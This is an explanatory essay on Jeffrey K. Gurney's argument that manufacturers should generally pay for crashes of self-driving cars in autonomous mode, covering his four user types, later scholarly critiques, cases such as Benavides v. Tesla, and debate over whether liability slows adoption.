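# Jeffrey K. Gurney's Case for Manufacturer Liability in Self-Driving Car Crashes: Influence and Critics

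## Gurney's argument that the manufacturer should pay

A self-driving car, which lawyers usually call an autonomous vehicle, uses sensors, maps and software to steer, brake and accelerate without a person at the controls. When an ordinary car crashes, a careless driver or the driver's insurer usually pays for the injuries. Self-driving cars crash too, but in autonomous mode, when the car's own system is driving instead of the person inside, there may be no careless driver. In *Don't Sue Me, I Was Just Lawfully Texting & Drunk*, Ravid (2015) asks who was negligent if the car drives badly and the human never touches the wheel. Ravid thanks Jeffrey K. Gurney for inspiring the title and lists Gurney's article as a products liability analysis, but does not discuss its argument at that point.

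In his 2013 article, "Sue My Car Not Me", Gurney argued that the manufacturer should generally be liable when a car crashes in autonomous mode. He was still a law student at the time and received his degree from the University of South Carolina in 2014, according to *Jeffrey K. Gurney*, a profile by Nelson Mullins, the law firm where he is now a partner. He later wrote a reference book on automated vehicle law, which the American Bar Association published in 2020.

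### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a driver looks down at a phone, runs a red light and hits a cyclist. To win a negligence suit, the cyclist has to show that the driver owed other people on the road reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the injury. Often more than one person was careless. According to a Hoover Institution paper, a crash involving several people in Arizona and many other states usually means weighing the fault of all of them. The rule of comparative fault then reduces an injured person's damages by their share of the blame.

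A claim against a manufacturer falls under products liability, the law that makes manufacturers and sellers of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. The injured person need not have bought the product, so a passenger in a friend's car can sue. The claim can rest on ordinary negligence. A paper from Brookings, a Washington research institute, gives the hypothetical example of a company that tests its automatic brakes only on dry roads and then sells them to people who drive in the rain. The claim can also rest on strict liability, which nearly all American state courts adopted in the decades after 1965. Under that rule, the plaintiff must prove that the product had an unreasonably dangerous defect, but the manufacturer can owe damages even if it took every possible care.

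Lawyers recognize three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. In an example from Brookings, one car leaves the factory with prototype braking software that the company never meant to sell. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, present in every unit, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. A warning defect is a failure of the instructions to explain how to use the product properly or what dangers remain even with proper use. *The Ultimate Insurance Policy* (Paolino, 2018) takes these definitions largely from Gurney. Paolino regards design claims as the greatest threat to makers of self-driving cars because one lost case can show a whole model line to be defective. That threat is one source of the fear that liability will slow innovation.

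Courts have two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Paolino illustrates it with a 1975 case about an above-ground swimming pool. An unsupervised two-year-old fell in and suffered brain damage, and the plaintiff argued that the pool should have had a self-closing gate. The court rejected the claim because an average buyer would know that such a pool is dangerous for small children. In 2013, when nobody could buy a self-driving car, it was much harder to say what consumers expected of one than what they expected of a pool.

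The risk-utility test treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. Brookings applies it to partial automation, in which the car drives but relies on a person to watch the road and take over. In its example, the person takes over too late and the car crashes. The injured party argues that the system should have warned the person earlier. The manufacturer replies that an earlier warning would need very expensive new sensors and would gain too little time to matter. A court then has to compare the real design with a hypothetical one, which can make a defect difficult to prove when the design is software.

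### The argument and its four users

*Product Liability and the Self-Driving Car* (2017), a blog post from the personal-injury firm William Mattar Accident Lawyers, summarizes Gurney's article in detail. According to the post, Gurney reasons that when a car crashes in autonomous mode, the car probably caused the crash, so liability starts with the manufacturer. It then "shifts back" to the user depending on the type of user and whether that person could have prevented the crash.

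Gurney's argument starts from a presumption about one car and its occupant. The presumption makes sense between those two, since only the car was driving, but it does not help much if another motorist ran the light. A car can also cause a crash without being defective, and products liability covers only defects. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, partly address this problem. They tested how well three current cars could follow British road rules, and in discussing liability they call Gurney's scheme "a more reasoned approach" than putting everything on the owner. In his scenario, as they describe it, a person takes a trip in a fully autonomous Google car, and the system malfunctions for three of the four kinds of user. A malfunction is not yet a proven defect, but it is much closer to one than a crash alone. Gurney (2018), in *Practice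 Implications for the Rise of Automated Vehicles*, acknowledged that academics were still actively discussing whether legal responsibility follows control to the manufacturer.

William Mattar Accident Lawyers quote Gurney's definitions of the four users. The Distracted user chooses to do something else, such as reading, eating or using a phone, and relies on the car completely. The Diminished Capabilities user has a reduced ability to drive, for instance because of age or drink, and would normally depend on others to drive. This group includes minors. The Disabled user has a physical disability, such as blindness, that rules out driving a traditional car, and could take the controls if the computer failed, but not safely. The Attentive user watches the road as a driver would, perhaps because they distrust the car or have nothing else to do, and so has a chance to foresee and prevent a crash.

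McLachlan and colleagues report a result for each user. A 2014 column in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, also applies Gurney's test to much the same people, but the results are the columnist's own.

| User | Gurney's result, as McLachlan and colleagues report it | The columnist's result in the Daily Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Manufacturer automatically liable | No fault on the user |
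| Diminished Capabilities | Manufacturer at least partly liable | No fault on the user |
| Distracted | Manufacturer at least partly liable | User partly liable if able to take over |
| Attentive | User alone liable | User partly liable |

The bottom row is surprising because, if McLachlan and colleagues are right, the only user who bears the whole loss is the one who behaves most like a careful driver. But they also note that the Attentive user's trip is the only one without a malfunction. Without a malfunction, there may be no defect for which the manufacturer is liable, and the user's sole liability could result from that as much as from paying attention. The four results therefore do not isolate the effect of attention, and it would be a mistake to read them as a clear ranking of users.

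### Why Gurney would not compare conduct

A manufacturer sued by its own customer can argue that the customer was not watching the road. Under ordinary comparative fault, the jury would weigh the car's defect against the customer's behavior, and someone reading a book would recover less than someone who was watching. Gurney objects that this defeats the "major purpose" of the car, which William Mattar Accident Lawyers describe as raising society's productivity. People are supposed to be able to work or read on the way, and reducing their damages for doing so makes the car less useful.

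An invented example shows the size of the effect. Two users suffer identical injuries in identical crashes, with damages of $100,000 each. One was reading and the other was watching the road. The jury puts 40% of the fault on the reader and 10% on the watchful user. Each recovers the damages less their own share:

- Reader: $100,000 × (1 − 0.40) = $60,000
- Watchful user: $100,000 × (1 − 0.10) = $90,000

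Reading has cost the first user $30,000, even though reading was what the car was for.

Gurney would have courts consider whether the user could have prevented the crash, instead of what the user was doing beforehand. If the steering fails half a second before impact, neither user could have prevented the crash, so neither is at fault and both recover the full $100,000. But suppose the car drifts toward a barrier for six seconds, and the watchful user sees it and has time to brake but does nothing. If the jury assigns that user 40% of the fault, the award falls to $60,000.

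The reader's award in the drifting car is harder to work out, because "ability" can mean two things. A court might consider what the reader could have done while looking at the page, in which case the reader could not have prevented the crash and recovers $100,000. Or it might ask whether someone with the reader's eyesight and driving skill could have looked up and braked, in which case the reader loses money too. Gurney's definitions, as William Mattar Accident Lawyers quote them, point to the first meaning, since only the Attentive user, of the four types, has the potential to foresee and prevent a crash. The Daily Journal columnist uses the second and holds a distracted user partly liable for failing to take over when able to.

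### Does the scheme reward inattention?

On the narrower interpretation, the user reading a book in the drifting car recovers $40,000 more than the one who kept watch. A user who understood the rule would therefore have a financial reason to look away. Getting drunk might bring the same advantage, since the Diminished Capabilities user may be drunk.

In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recounts that the safety driver was distracted by a phone until half a second before impact and could have avoided the crash by paying attention. Uber had also disabled the system's emergency braking. Taken literally, the narrow test would excuse the driver for being distracted, which seems plainly wrong for someone whose job was to watch. The case does not refute Gurney's scheme, because his users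 are customers and not paid monitors, but it does show that the ability to avoid a crash cannot be the whole test where somebody has a duty to pay attention.

Similar worries came up in Britain when the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales consulted on whether people in automated cars should be allowed to do other things. Thompsons Solicitors compared the role to operating heavy machinery, where the remedy for monotony is concentration and breaks, never distraction. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, doubted that drivers would respect any limits, given how many already text at the wheel. These objections mostly concerned cars that may still need a person to take over at short notice.

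One possible reply is to adopt the wider interpretation of ability. The columnist in the Daily Journal imagines a passenger who is reading the news when snow begins to fall, knows that the car should not drive itself in such weather, and lets it continue until it skids into another vehicle. This passenger is partly at fault, and looking away does not give them immunity. But the wider interpretation can bring back the penalty for reading that Gurney wanted to remove. The snow example avoids this only because the passenger's fault is knowingly leaving the system on, which would be just as bad if they had not been reading.

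A better reply depends on whether the car is supposed to need someone watching it. If it does, inattention is a fault and the law should treat it as one. But someone who reads in a car that is safe without a watcher has done nothing wrong, so there is no lapse to reward. The British commissions later proposed a similar test, under which a vehicle should not count as self-driving if its user needs to monitor the road or the way it drives. The user could still have to respond to a clear and timely demand to take over. Mills & Reeve's *Automated Vehicles* (2021), a law firm's response to the commissions, quotes the test. When a car meets it, it makes sense for the manufacturer to pay, because the manufacturer can fix the software and the person reading cannot.

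This still leaves the Attentive user worse off than the reader, though the difference is easier to defend if it applies only to people who saw the danger and let it happen. The commissions considered something close to this in criminal law. RoSPA's *Response to Law Commission Consultation Paper, Automated Vehicles*, from a British accident-prevention charity, reproduces their question whether a user who is aware of a risk of serious injury should commit an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to avert it. There is also a practical reason to keep the duty to intervene narrow. *Automated Vehicles Law Commission Consultation 2019* (2019), another response to the commissions, points out that a user may grab the controls in the mistaken belief that a crash is coming, and so cause one that the system would have avoided. A watchful user who fears paying for every missed chance to intervene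 will presumably do this more often.

The scheme still fails for partial automation, where safety depends partly on the driver's attention. Robertson (2024), however, argues in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* that drivers who have come to trust the system cannot always retake control in time, and that the automaker is then likely to face primary liability, perhaps reduced for the driver's comparative fault. This resembles the comparison of conduct that Gurney rejected, but it applies to cars whose drivers must stay attentive.

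The Google car of 2013 falls between the two. Paolino, citing Gurney, describes a prototype that needed a person behind the wheel and, when it could not determine what to do, gave a warning and handed back control. Someone reading in that car could reasonably ignore the road until the warning came, but not afterward.

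## How later scholars used and disputed the argument

### What citing works take from Gurney

Several later works cite "Sue My Car Not Me" without discussing it. For example, Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, lists it in a footnote with 17 other works. The footnote supports the general point that companies could be liable in a much greater share of crashes once a system makes the driving decisions. Scholars broadly agreed on that by 2017, so the citation is not evidence of what Smith thought of Gurney's four users or his objection to comparing conduct.

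Ravid, whose paper credits Gurney for its title, is concerned with the injured pedestrian or ordinary motorist who never chose to use the technology, whereas Gurney's four types of user all ride inside the car. Sorting users into these types may decide whether the manufacturer or the user owes the pedestrian money, but it does not make either claim easier to prove. Ravid expects the mix of software, machinery and a deliberately inattentive human to make proof more expensive.

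Robertson quotes the article's thesis, that the makers of the technology should pay for most crashes in autonomous mode, to support a statement that claims against carmakers generally fall under products liability. This slightly blurs the difference between what Gurney thought the law should do and what it does. She also cites him for the narrower point that people injured by faulty software will probably have to argue that the design was defective.

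Webb (2016), in *Products Liability and Autonomous Vehicles*, relies on Gurney more heavily and disagrees with him in places. Webb quotes Gurney's view that current products liability law will not be able to "adequately assess" fault in self-driving car crashes, and contrasts him with writers who look to legislatures. Gurney thought manufacturers should usually pay, but he doubted that existing law would let injured people make them pay by proving a defect.

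The clearest opponent is Casey (2019), whose *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* names Gurney among the scholars who would abandon fault and hold manufacturers strictly liable. That description fits Gurney's treatment of manufacturers better than his treatment of users, for whom it still matters whether they could have prevented the crash. Casey responds to the group as a whole and mentions Gurney only in the footnotes.

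### Proving that software is defective

Gurney's doubts begin with the doctrine of manufacturing defects. Courts had not applied it to software, because writing software produces nothing tangible. Also, if every car in a model line runs the same bad code, none of them departs from the design. Robertson mentions an error that might still count as a manufacturing defect, in which a programmer types a speed limit of 255 mph instead of 25.

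Some courts get around this with the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. Gurney, as Webb quotes him, thought the doctrine too limited to help much. Some states reject it, and others require a fairly new car, a part that nobody has repaired, and an expert who can rule out every other cause. Robertson found states still divided in 2024. In a 2022 case about a software-controlled pacemaker, for example, a federal appeals court noted that Texas law does not generally accept a malfunction alone as proof of a defect.

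For design defects, the risk-utility test usually requires the plaintiff to point to a safer algorithm that was feasible when the company sold the car. Webb, citing Gurney, expects suitable experts to be scarce and expensive. Webb also thinks self-driving cars are too complex for the consumer-expectations test. Gurney argued that people can form expectations of a car without understanding its complexity. This seems right, since a passenger need not know how a laser sensor works to expect the car to stop for a bus. Webb also objects that manufacturers would have to warn buyers about the car's limits while advertising its safety. That would make the cars harder to market, but it is not obvious why it should prevent a jury from deciding what buyers expected.

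### Comparing the car with a human or another machine

Smith thinks that many injury claims will depend on whether the system drove unreasonably, and that plaintiffs will be able to show this by arguing that either a human driver or a comparable automated system could have done better in the same circumstances.

The human comparison fits the consumer-expectations test, since a buyer probably expects the car to drive at least as well as she would. It can also fit the risk-utility test if the plaintiff argues that the safer design was a car with a person supervising it. The machine comparison depends on whether a reasonable change would have prevented the injury. Changing a few lines of code might cost almost nothing, and evidence that the system had prevented thousands of other injuries generally would not help the manufacturer.

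A crash in Mountain View, California, in February 2016 shows how the comparisons might work. A Google test car moving at about two miles an hour pulled into the path of a city bus, and nobody was hurt. The software had predicted that the bus would yield, but so had the test driver, which makes it hard to argue that a human would have done better. Google then changed the software to treat buses as less likely to yield. For the machine comparison, a plaintiff would need to point to a better system. The new version looks like one, but Smith notes that it might still attempt a similar maneuver. Webb adds that the rules of evidence in some jurisdictions would keep a later update out of court.

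In Smith's other example, the driver of car A carelessly runs a stop sign at a rural intersection and hits car B, seriously injuring the people inside. If a responsible human was driving car B, that driver is unlikely to owe anything. If car B was driving itself, its occupants can argue that the system should have detected that car A was not slowing down, predicted that it would run the sign, and taken evasive action. A jury might expect such expert defensive driving from a machine even if it would not expect it from a person.

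The occupants have good reason to try this, because the driver of car A may have little insurance and few assets. Even if the jury puts most of the fault on that driver, the occupants might recover some or all of their damages from car B's manufacturer. Here defect law could go further than Gurney's presumption, which is based on the idea that the car probably caused the crash.

Webb would keep only the comparison with other machines. Under a proposed "reasonable car standard", the manufacturer would be liable only if its car did not act as another reasonable automated vehicle would have. Lawyers would compare the data recorded before the crash with data from similar vehicles in similar situations, which should cost less than having experts argue over lines of code. Passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars could all use the standard.

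Webb's standard could miss a fault that all automated cars share. Suppose every automated car on the market misreads a police officer's hand signals, and one of them drives into a closed street and hits somebody. Almost any human driver would have stopped, so Smith's human comparison would count against the manufacturer. Webb's standard would not, because the other automated cars would have made the same mistake. Webb concedes that the first cars would provide too small a sample for reliable comparisons, and that manufacturers may be reluctant to release their data, though a court could order them to.

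Webb and Gurney also differ over crashworthiness, the duty to design a car so that it limits its occupants' injuries in a crash. Gurney sets this duty aside because it concerns the car's structure, which matters in the same way whether or not the car drives itself. Webb replies that software might have to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a group of children, and that the choice affects how badly the occupants are hurt. But Webb does not want crashworthiness law to settle such cases, because a duty owed to the occupants would always mean sacrificing the children.

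Gurney examined such choices in a 2016 article, "Crashing into the Unknown". According to Webb, Gurney argued that courts could not infer an intent to injure from the software, because the manufacturer would prefer that nobody be harmed. Smith, without mentioning Gurney's article, regretted that trolley problems had begun to displace liability in public discussion.

### Why small claims may never reach a court

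Even a good legal test does little to help someone who cannot afford to apply it. Smith compared about a decade of American verdicts from a commercial database. The awards below are medians for the cases plaintiffs won.

| Injury and type of claim | Cases | Defendant won | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motor-vehicle injuries, negligence | 81,842 | 35% | $30,000 |
| All motor-vehicle injuries, products liability | 4,706 | 53% | $2,000,000 |
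| Motor-vehicle deaths, negligence | 2,670 | 38% | $2,000,000 |
| Motor-vehicle deaths, products liability | 230 | 64% | $5,000,000 |

For all injuries, the median product award is about 67 times the median negligence award. Among deaths, where the injuries are more alike, the ratio falls to 2.5. Much of the larger gap therefore probably comes from the kinds of injury that people bring product claims over, rather than from juries being more generous when a manufacturer is paying. Smith also points out that the median across all product verdicts, including those that plaintiffs lost, is zero. The database almost certainly contains some miscoded cases, and awards can change after the verdict, so the figures are only a rough guide.

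Smith attributes the missing small claims to the cost of proof. If a passenger broke a wrist and lost $30,000, and an expert charged $40,000 to examine the braking software (both figures are invented), the passenger would lose money even after winning. A lawyer paid a share of the award would not take the case. If a careless human driver had caused the same injury, a police report and a witness might have been enough to prove the claim.

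If recovery rates and awards stay as they are, Smith expects that after a shift from driver liability to products liability, plaintiffs would generally pursue claims only for significant injuries, win less often, and receive somewhat more when they won. This is a serious problem for Gurney's position, because a rule that makes the manufacturer responsible in principle could leave people with minor injuries worse off than when they could blame a driver.

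On the other hand, a manufacturer can usually pay damages. Many people with good claims against careless drivers never sue, because the driver has too little insurance and no other assets worth pursuing. Smith takes some evidence of the size of this problem from the car-rental business. Until Congress ended the practice in 2005, some states held rental companies liable for their customers' careless driving, and industry representatives put the cost at more than $100 million a year. Smith infers that victims probably could not have collected that money from the drivers. The industry was lobbying for relief when it gave this figure, which may therefore be too high, but it suggests that victims benefit considerably when the defendant can pay.

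### Inferring fault from the crash

Casey believes that scholars have exaggerated the difficulty of proof. A plaintiff need not find the faulty line of code, because a jury can infer fault from the circumstances under the rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The rule also matters for products liability, since a design-defect claim requires something close to fault even though lawyers call the liability strict.

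Casey's main precedent is the litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning. The plaintiffs could not isolate the cause in the software, but an Oklahoma jury inferred that Toyota was at fault and awarded $3 million in 2013. Toyota then moved to settle more than 400 other cases. Casey also observes that nobody fully understands how the human brain drives a car, yet courts still decide cases about human drivers by relying on traffic codes, road signs and other rules about behavior. Casey sees no reason why similar rules could not work for machines.

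Self-driving cars should make such inferences easier, because they constantly record their surroundings to navigate. Casey counted 120 crashes involving automated vehicles in California between January 2014 and September 2018. The automated system was in control in 86 of them, and Casey reports that none of the 86 led to a significant dispute over fault.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. People have little reason to contest fault when a crash does little damage, so the lack of significant contests in 86 cases does not show what would happen after a death. It is also hard to reconcile with Casey's opening example. In December 2017 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, began to change lanes in San Francisco, returned to its original lane and knocked down a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had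 driven negligently. That seems like a contest over fault, unless "significant" is meant to exclude it.

Parties can also dispute recorded data. Smith cites a case in which a carmaker persuaded the court that its own data recorder was unreliable. Still, Casey has a good answer to part of Gurney's worry. Gurney had considered using the malfunction doctrine to infer a defect, but found the doctrine too restricted. One restriction he listed was the need to rule out other causes. A detailed log can help an expert do that, but it cannot help in a state that refuses to infer a defect from a malfunction at all.

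### Who pays when a person and a system share the driving

For partial automation, Casey asks whether the system was active at the critical moment and whether a human was still expected to step in. In 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, running the company's Autopilot system, hit a truck. Casey regards Brown as responsible for responding, because the system still relied on him. Casey's answer would change if a software error had suddenly accelerated the car into the truck and left Brown no chance to intervene. Although Casey rejects Gurney's remedy, the two agree that a person's opportunity to prevent the crash should affect who is liable.

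Carmakers commonly argue that the person in the driver's seat is fully responsible whenever the system requires supervision. Robertson thinks this is probably wrong under current law and also unfair. Drivers need at least two or three seconds to recognize that a warning calls for action, and those using partial automation may brake up to 1.5 seconds later than those steering for themselves. A car going 70 miles an hour travels about 150 feet in those 1.5 seconds, and telling drivers to stay alert does not eliminate the delay.

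A plaintiff can therefore argue that the design should have done more to keep the driver attentive. Some systems will not run unless a camera can see the driver, while others keep working with the camera covered. Tesla's system detected pressure on the steering wheel, and one company sold a small weight, the "Autopilot Buddy", that reduced warnings to drivers whose hands were off the wheel. The federal road-safety agency told the company to stop in June 2018, but Amazon was still selling versions three years later. Manufacturers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and after 2018 they could hardly claim that this misuse was unforeseeable.

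Even when an injured driver proves a defect, the jury may reduce the award for the driver's own carelessness. Gurney objected to such reductions, but whether his objection matters in practice depends on the state. Nebraska does not reduce a strict products liability award for the plaintiff's negligence, while Iowa does. A driver who was reading could therefore recover full damages in Nebraska but much less in Iowa for the same kind of crash in the same car.

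It is not clear whom juries will blame. Robertson suggests that they may judge drivers harshly, because everybody recognizes speeding or playing with a phone as careless. Experiments suggest the opposite. In one, sitting judges assigned more fault to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver, and awarded more compensation when the vehicle had caused the crash.

A federal jury in Miami faced the question in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. A Tesla driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, had reached down for a dropped phone in 2019. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was:

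$129 million × 0.33 ≈ $43 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

The verdict contradicts the carmakers' claim that the driver is solely responsible. But it only partly supports Robertson's prediction that the manufacturer would face primary liability, since the jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla. Most of the money Tesla was ordered to pay was punitive damages rather than compensation.

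Gurney's scheme would not have settled the case. The driver resembles his Distracted user, but Autopilot required supervision, and the driver also had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. A jury might divide the fault quite differently if a driver looked away but did not press the accelerator.

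## Whether manufacturer liability slows the technology

Gurney's rule would move the cost of many crashes from drivers and their insurers to manufacturers. Some legal scholars think this could do harm even if the manufacturers deserve to pay. A manufacturer that expects large liability costs may raise its prices or delay a car's release. More people would then keep driving themselves, and some would die in crashes that a self-driving car would have avoided.

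### How a safer car can cost its manufacturer more

Marchant and Lindor (2012) made this argument in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, a year before Gurney's article appeared. They cite a federal study of 5,471 crashes. The driver was the primary cause of 5,096 of them, and a vehicle problem was the primary cause of only 130. Most crashes caused by drivers should disappear when cars drive themselves. But when a self-driving car does crash, its system probably failed or met a situation nobody programmed it to handle. Injured people will then usually sue the manufacturer, which has money and is responsible for the finished car.

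An invented example shows how manufacturers can lose while everyone else gains. Suppose crashes in a small state cost $100 million a year, of which manufacturers pay $3 million. Self-driving cars cut the total to $50 million, but manufacturers now pay 60% of it, or $30 million, ten times what they paid before. They can try to recover the money by raising prices, but Marchant and Lindor expect buyers to undervalue protection against future risks and so buy too few of the cars.

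A good safety record may not help much in court. After a crash, an expert can nearly always describe a small design change that would have prevented it, at a cost that looks trivial next to a death. In the 1990s General Motors defended its pickup trucks with fuel tanks outside the frame by arguing that they were safer overall than most vehicles. Juries still found against the company, and one awarded $101 million in punitive damages. Another jury awarded $18.5 million to a woman and her family because the passenger airbags in their vehicle had not deployed, although regulators did not yet require passenger airbags.

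Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), add that manufacturers may pay for crashes that other people cause. They think plaintiffs could use the argument from Smith's stop-sign example in almost any crash. They point to Nilsson, the motorcyclist whom the San Francisco police blamed for his own collision. General Motors settled with him in 2018, on terms his lawyer called satisfactory. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if the car had been conventional. But the terms are secret, and the company may have paid a small sum to avoid a larger legal bill.

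They also predict that jurors will be especially harsh on unfamiliar artificial intelligence, and that punitive damages will be larger and more frequent than in past car cases. They think these effects combined could make manufacturers pay more in total even as crashes become rarer. When they wrote, they were extrapolating from older products and from research on how jurors think. The punitive award in *Benavides* fits the prediction, but that case involved partial automation, and a jury might react differently to a car that needs no supervision.

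### Abbott's case for weaker liability

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) wants to change the law for this reason. He lists "Sue My Car Not Me" in a footnote, among works on how existing law handles self-driving car crashes, but does not answer its argument.

Abbott imagines a business choosing between a human driver and a machine that cost the same. He considers a defect easier to prove than negligence, so injuries cost more when the machine causes them. The manufacturer raises its price to cover the extra cost, which gives the business a reason to prefer the human driver even when the machine is safer.

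He supports the case for faster adoption with some arithmetic. A human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer one per billion, and each of them covers 10 billion miles:

- Human and computer: 100 + 10 = 110 deaths
- Human and a computer made ten times safer: 100 + 1 = 101 deaths
- Two of the original computers: 10 + 10 = 20 deaths

In Abbott's example, replacing the human driver saves 90 lives and improving the computer saves nine. He concludes that once machines are safer than people, the law should accept a weaker incentive to improve them if more people will then use them. Under his rule, a manufacturer that proved its system was safer than a person on average would be liable only when the car drove negligently. Strict liability would return if the system later proved much more dangerous than predicted.

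On these numbers, weaker liability would still save lives on balance if it prevented the tenfold improvement but moved just over a tenth of the human's miles to the computer. The calculation changes as computers take over. When they drive all 20 billion miles, the same improvement saves 18 lives out of 20, and there is no human driver left to replace. Abbott also doesn't estimate how many drivers a change in the liability rule would replace, and his argument depends on that number.

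Abbott's rule also faces a legal difficulty, because strict liability for a defective design is often close to negligence already. Plaintiffs in Smith's verdict data also lost more often when they sued over a product than when they sued over negligent driving. Under Abbott's rule, courts would judge the car's driving rather than its design, so victims would not have to identify a better algorithm. That might make some claims easier to win and raise manufacturers' costs.

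### The size of the bill and doubts about its size

Smith separates exposure, the amount a company will have to pay, from the company's uncertainty about that amount. People who call liability an obstacle tend to combine the two. A manufacturer that knows it will pay $1,000 a year for each car can include that in the car's price. If it knows only that the figure will be between $200 and $5,000 (the numbers are invented), it may charge for the worst case or wait, and insurers may refuse to cover it.

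The remedies also differ. A cap on damages reduces a manufacturer's exposure, whereas a clear rule reduces uncertainty even if the manufacturer pays for everything. A firm version of Gurney's rule could raise the manufacturer's expected costs and make them easier to predict.

John Villasenor's 2014 paper for Brookings, which does not name Gurney, mostly addresses uncertainty about liability. Villasenor argues that products liability has adapted to new technology for half a century, and that courts can settle questions about self-driving cars as they come up, so there is no need to resolve them before the cars go on sale. He also opposes letting Congress override state liability law, because Congress would then have to devise the right standards for the whole country, and any mistakes would apply in every state. He thinks the threat of liability gives manufacturers a strong reason to make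 the cars safe.

One of his examples is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. Regulators estimate that it saved about 2,200 lives between 2008 and 2010, and courts had little trouble dealing with it. The example shows that courts can deal with software in a car. It is less useful for predicting what manufacturers will do when they take on drivers' crash costs, because a driver with stability control is still driving and still pays for most crashes.

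Smith cites a more direct precedent, a 1993 report for the Federal Highway Administration, which warned that liability would probably deter companies from developing advanced vehicle control systems unless the federal government limited it. Over the next two decades, carmakers released many such systems and invested heavily in automated driving without any special exemption from liability. This refutes the strongest form of the warning, though the systems might have arrived sooner or cost less under a more lenient liability rule.

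Taxi and delivery companies can already owe damages for a driver's negligence, even if they hired and trained the driver carefully. Smith notes that these companies add the cost to the price of a ride or a pizza, and people keep buying both. One large car-rental company put its liability settlements at 8% to 11% of revenue in the early 1990s, close to the share of car-ownership costs that an ordinary motorist spends on liability insurance.

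### What full liability might cost

Smith expects the industry to carry "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs, and tries to work out how big the slice might be. He starts with $975 billion, a rough figure for the yearly cost of American crashes that includes pain and suffering as well as medical bills and damaged cars. He then supposes that every vehicle drives itself and that the industry pays 54% of the cost:

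$975 billion × 0.54 ≈ $527 billion a year

What this means for a customer depends on how the companies collect it. The table gives Smith's rounded results.

| How the industry collects the money | Divide $527 billion by | No reduction in crash costs | Crash costs halved | Crash costs cut by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the price of each new car | 17.5 million cars | $30,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 |
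| As a yearly fee on every registered car | 260 million cars | $2,000 | $1,000 | $400 |
| As a charge for each mile | 3.15 trillion miles | 17 cents | 8 cents | 3 cents |

The $30,000 is roughly 15 years of the $2,000 fee paid in advance, because there are about 15 registered cars for each one sold in a year. It is large next to the price of the average new car, which was just under $35,000 at the time. Drivers would also save the roughly $520 a year they were spending on liability coverage, which is about half of the $1,000 fee and more than the $400 fee.

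Smith calls the 54% "essentially arbitrary". Insurers were covering that share of the economic costs of crashes, then $242 billion, and he applies it to a total about four times as large to allow for victims recovering more from manufacturers than from drivers. Raising or lowering the share by ten percentage points changes the charge by about three cents a mile. Using economic costs alone would cut all the figures to about a third. But the figures could also be too low, because Smith assumes that legal expenses stay at 1.3% of crash costs, which seems low for lawsuits that need software experts, and he makes no separate allowance for the punitive damages that worry Marchant and Bazzi. He says the true cost could be many times higher or lower.

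Even so, the estimate is useful for comparing liability with the other costs of a trip. Eight cents a mile is equivalent to gasoline rising by about $1.70 a gallon. Gas prices rose by a similar amount between 2002 and 2008, and Americans drove almost as much as before. Smith warns that the comparison is imperfect, because commuters can get to work without a self-driving car.

The sums are much more favorable for taxis. In Smith's example, an Uber ride in Atlanta costs $1.13 a mile, and the driver receives about 85 cents of that. A company that no longer paid the driver could cover 17 cents a mile in liability and have plenty left, although it would also have to pay for the sensors and for people to look after the cars. Even so, the ride would be cheaper without liability, and more people would presumably take it.

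### What companies have done

In 2015 Volvo promised to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, and Google and Daimler accepted that they would be liable if their technology was at fault. Volvo's promise sounds a lot like Gurney's thesis. But Smith reads all three statements as little more than acknowledgments of existing law, since they leave room to argue about who caused a crash and how much the victim should get. Still, the statements suggest that these companies did not regard the law as an absolute bar to the technology.

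Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, has since expanded without waiting for Congress to limit its liability. It opened a paid service in a Phoenix suburb in 2018, at first with a person in the driver's seat of most cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring such services, Waymo's cars had covered 170.7 million miles with no human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. By September the company was reporting 271 million, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

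Insurance claims give a better idea of the harm those miles cause. The latest comparison dates from December 2024, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a review and analysis of crash data from October 2026, still cites the same research team for claims evidence. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, provided a benchmark for human drivers from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, adjusted for the zip codes where Waymo operates. The researchers compared this with liability claims from 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo (2024) reports reductions of 86% and 90% when the comparison is with recent human-driven models that have features such as automatic emergency braking.

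Musselwhite (2024), in *Waymo shows 90% fewer claims than advanced human-driven vehicles*, reports that the property-damage figure is based on nine claims. An 88% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 75 over the same distance, a gap too large to be due to chance. Waymo supplied one side of the comparison and Swiss Re the other, and both have a commercial interest in the business.

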